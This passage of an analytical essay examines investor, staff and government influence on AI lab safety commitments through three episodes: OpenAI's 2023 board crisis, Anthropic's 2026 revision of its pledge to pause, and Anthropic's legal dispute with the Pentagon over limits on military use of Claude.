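| November 20 | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees sign a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resign. |
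| November 21 | The board agrees to reinstate Altman. Three of the four directors who dismissed him leave. |

Investors had two ways to put pressure on the board that weekend. One was the planned sale of staff shares to Thrive Capital and others, at a valuation of more than $80 billion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that staff had had few earlier chances to sell. At that price, an employee who owned 0.01% of the company could expect about $8 million, and might get nothing if the sale collapsed. Press reports said that Thrive and other backers wanted Altman back and that the sale was in doubt without him. The buyers could not overrule the directors, but their hesitation meant that Altman's removal could cost the staff a lot of money.

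The other lever was Microsoft's job offer, which made the staff's threat believable. An employer didn't need OpenAI shares to make such an offer. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of OpenAI researchers who joined his company. But Microsoft also had the servers and a license to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much the same work there. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that week that Microsoft could continue if OpenAI disappeared. Those advantages came from contracts, not from its shares. The cap on returns at the time didn't help the directors either. Microsoft's 49% stake was worth about $39 billion at the planned sale price, less than half its reported cap of $92 billion, so Microsoft still had plenty to lose.

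The staff's letter was probably decisive, because a lab without researchers is worth little. Employees may have signed it for reasons other than money. The directors had given little explanation for dismissing Altman, and many employees were loyal to him. Even an employee paid only a salary would have disliked a decision that might destroy their employer. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control future superhuman AI, called for the board to resign. He left six months later, complaining that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed the letter.

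It is also unclear how much the dismissal had to do with safety. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had an interest in that conclusion, since it was keeping Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

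Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025 that he had sent the board's three independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors acted "apparently at least in part" because they thought OpenAI's safety mission required it. Most likely, the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, and safety was one of several matters on which they needed to trust him.

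The episode shows who could control OpenAI, but it doesn't test a particular safety commitment, because the directors were not holding back a dangerous model. If they had delayed a model's release by six months and published evidence of a flaw in it, more of the staff might have backed them. Investors could still have used the share sale and Microsoft's contracts against the delay.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

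The second episode does concern a central safety commitment. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fell behind.

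The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, but those cases now depend on its rivals. The promise covers "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation when Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate | Earlier policy | Policy of February 2026 |
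|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Pause | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every rival with a comparable model has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its safeguards match theirs |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay |

A delay costs the most in the last row. In the six-month example, the lab loses $3 billion because customers go elsewhere, which they can do only if a rival sells something comparable. If that rival is careless, the new policy doesn't require the delay.

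Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could no longer show that a model's risks were low, but they couldn't show that they were high either. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, while longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and finished after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had also moved slowly on AI safety, and one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

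Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, gives a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had pushed for the change for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the expected safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore be "extremely damaging to the company". He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

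That is evidence of commercial pressure on safety judgments, from someone in a position to feel it. Karnofsky doesn't attribute the pressure to investors, and neither does Anthropic in its explanations. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Wall Street Journal also attributed the change to competition. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls that reading oversimplified but not wrong. The public record shows pressure from competitors but none from investors. Investors had agreed to put in $30 billion earlier that month, while the old promise still stood, so the promise evidently hadn't deterred them.

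Investors may still have influenced the decision without saying anything. A promise to stop for years would have threatened their returns, and managers who need more money can see that without being told. Karnofsky also has a conflict of interest, because he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders. But his main argument is that a company that pauses alone gives up its influence while others carry on, and that the public would probably dismiss the pause as a false alarm. This argument would apply equally to a lab funded by donations. If Anthropic's leaders believed it, they would probably have changed the policy even without investors' money at stake.

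Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when rivals made no similar commitments, but he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Both views can be true, because Anthropic followed its rules for changing the promise but changed it before keeping it could become a burden.

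Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not have to consent to the new version of the safety policy. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. Under the new version, if Anthropic decides to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report that justifies the decision. That could let the trustees stop a release, unless the company revises the policy again. The changelog in a later version lists four more revisions by July 8, 2026.

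### The dispute with the Pentagon

On the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic's leaders met the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to discuss a different set of promises. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out certain uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that the Defense Department told Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

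The limit on weapons closely fits the definition of a safety commitment, because Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the task. It objected to surveillance partly because of reliability and partly because existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Both limits existed only in writing, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the department used the model.

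At the meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or possibly use emergency production powers to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced a ban on defense contractors doing business with the company.

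Investors responded in different ways:

- **Private appeals for a settlement.** According to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), investors told Anthropic's executives that they supported the company but wanted a solution, and some called their contacts in the administration. The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq were among those in touch with the company. One person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".
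- **Caution from one of the largest investors.** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the matter came up with Hegseth, reports Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. Other investors stayed silent too, though one said Anthropic had asked for silence. A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia did write to the department to express concern, without naming Anthropic.
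- **Open disagreement among smaller holders.** Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six people who had invested. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with the company's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected it to be good for business and thought it right even if it wasn't.

Neither Reuters nor Mathews reports that a major investor told Amodei to abandon the two limits. Investors mainly wanted to prevent a ban on Anthropic's products at every Pentagon contractor. Some told Reuters that Amodei couldn't be seen to give in, because that would alienate a core group of employees and the customers his stand had attracted. Groups of employees at Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also supported Anthropic. They published an open letter linking its stand to their own demands for disclosure about sales to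 the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

OpenAI quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon for classified work, and the State Department switched from Anthropic to OpenAI. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI argued against the label on Anthropic. Because OpenAI was willing to take the work, Anthropic's refusal was less likely to change what the military could do, but Anthropic still kept both limits.

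Anthropic turned out to be able to afford its refusal. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Sales to businesses, about 80% of revenue, were a larger risk because many companies also work for the government. Yet Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and in May investors put in another $65 billion at two and a half times the February valuation. The refusal is good evidence that worried investors without votes could not dictate Anthropic's policy. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a commitment cost billions and was popular with nobody.

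The government had more effect on Anthropic than the investors did. Its demands came before Anthropic gave up most of the original restrictions, and its penalties are still partly in force. Anthropic challenged two government designations, made under different laws, in separate courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, 2026, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

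On September 25, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks. The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s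 Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

### Are staff and suppliers the real threat?

*Amoral Drift*, published in 2025 before the two Anthropic episodes, gives the best-developed theory of these events. It proposes that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. They weakened ordinary shareholders, who already had little power over a private startup. But they were short of cash, so they paid their "superstakeholders", the staff and suppliers they couldn't do without, partly in equity.

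Employees on fixed salaries and suppliers awaiting payment normally prefer a cautious company, because they could lose their job or payment if a gamble fails and would gain little if it succeeds. Employees who also hold equity, however, share in the gains. AI researchers also have less to fear from a failure than most employees, because other labs want to hire them. *Amoral Drift* concludes that the people with the most power over a lab want it to take profitable risks, that nobody equally powerful opposes them, and that drift toward profit may be inevitable.

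| Episode | Staff paid in equity | Investors who are also suppliers | Support for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Threatened to leave unless Altman returned | Microsoft offered them jobs | Strong on power, weak on motive |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2026 | An employee led the change; no known staff campaign for it | No known role | Weak |
| The Pentagon, 2026 | Some investors expected them to resist a concession | Amazon avoided taking sides in public | Contradicts it |

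The theory is most convincing about power, since Microsoft and the staff achieved in five days what no shareholder vote could have. It is less convincing about motive, because staff paid only a salary might well have signed the letter too. The theory isn't needed to explain the 2026 policy change, because competition explains it without any pressure from staff or suppliers.

The Pentagon dispute provides the best argument against the idea that equity makes staff put profit first. Anthropic's employees owned equity, and the company was arranging for them to sell some of it to investors at the time, much as OpenAI's staff were about to do in 2023. If they had put profit first, they should have wanted a quick settlement, but investors expected them to oppose one. Employees' power to leave can protect a safety commitment or destroy it, depending on what they believe and whom the lab has hired.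 Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors were damaging their own mission in 2023. If so, the staff who stopped them may have helped the mission.

A defender of the theory can fairly answer that the Pentagon limits did Anthropic little harm and made it popular, so employees could support them without giving up much. Nobody has yet seen whether a lab's staff would defend a delay that took billions off the value of their shares. As Anthropic hires more people who come mainly for the pay, its early employees' attitudes also become a poorer guide to what its staff would do.

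*Amoral Drift* suggests several ways to change what equity rewards. A lab could give staff more shares if it met safety goals over three years, and fewer if it had accidents. But safety is hard to measure, the worst harms may appear long after the shares have been awarded, and whoever measures safety controls everyone's pay. *Amoral Drift* would give that job to an outside body such as Anthropic's trust. Karnofsky's experience suggests another problem, because he already felt pressure to find that models were below the danger line, and a bonus for good safety results would add to it.

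A lab could also borrow from people who share its mission and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers. One kind of bond needs no repayment if the lab meets its social goals. A lab that had borrowed $3 billion this way would lose $3 billion in profit from the six-month delay but save the same amount in repayments. Another kind is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. If $10 billion of this debt would become 5% of a lab worth $1 trillion, dropping the delay would earn the owners $3 billion but give the lenders shares worth $50 billion in place of a $10 billion debt. Even owners who cared only about money would therefore keep the promise.

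Few lenders would offer such terms on the scale a leading lab needs, as *Amoral Drift* acknowledges. The contract would also have to define what counts as abandoning the mission. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. Karnofsky calls the new policy a better way to reduce risk, while critics call it a broken promise. Lenders with $50 billion in shares at stake would have taken that dispute to court.
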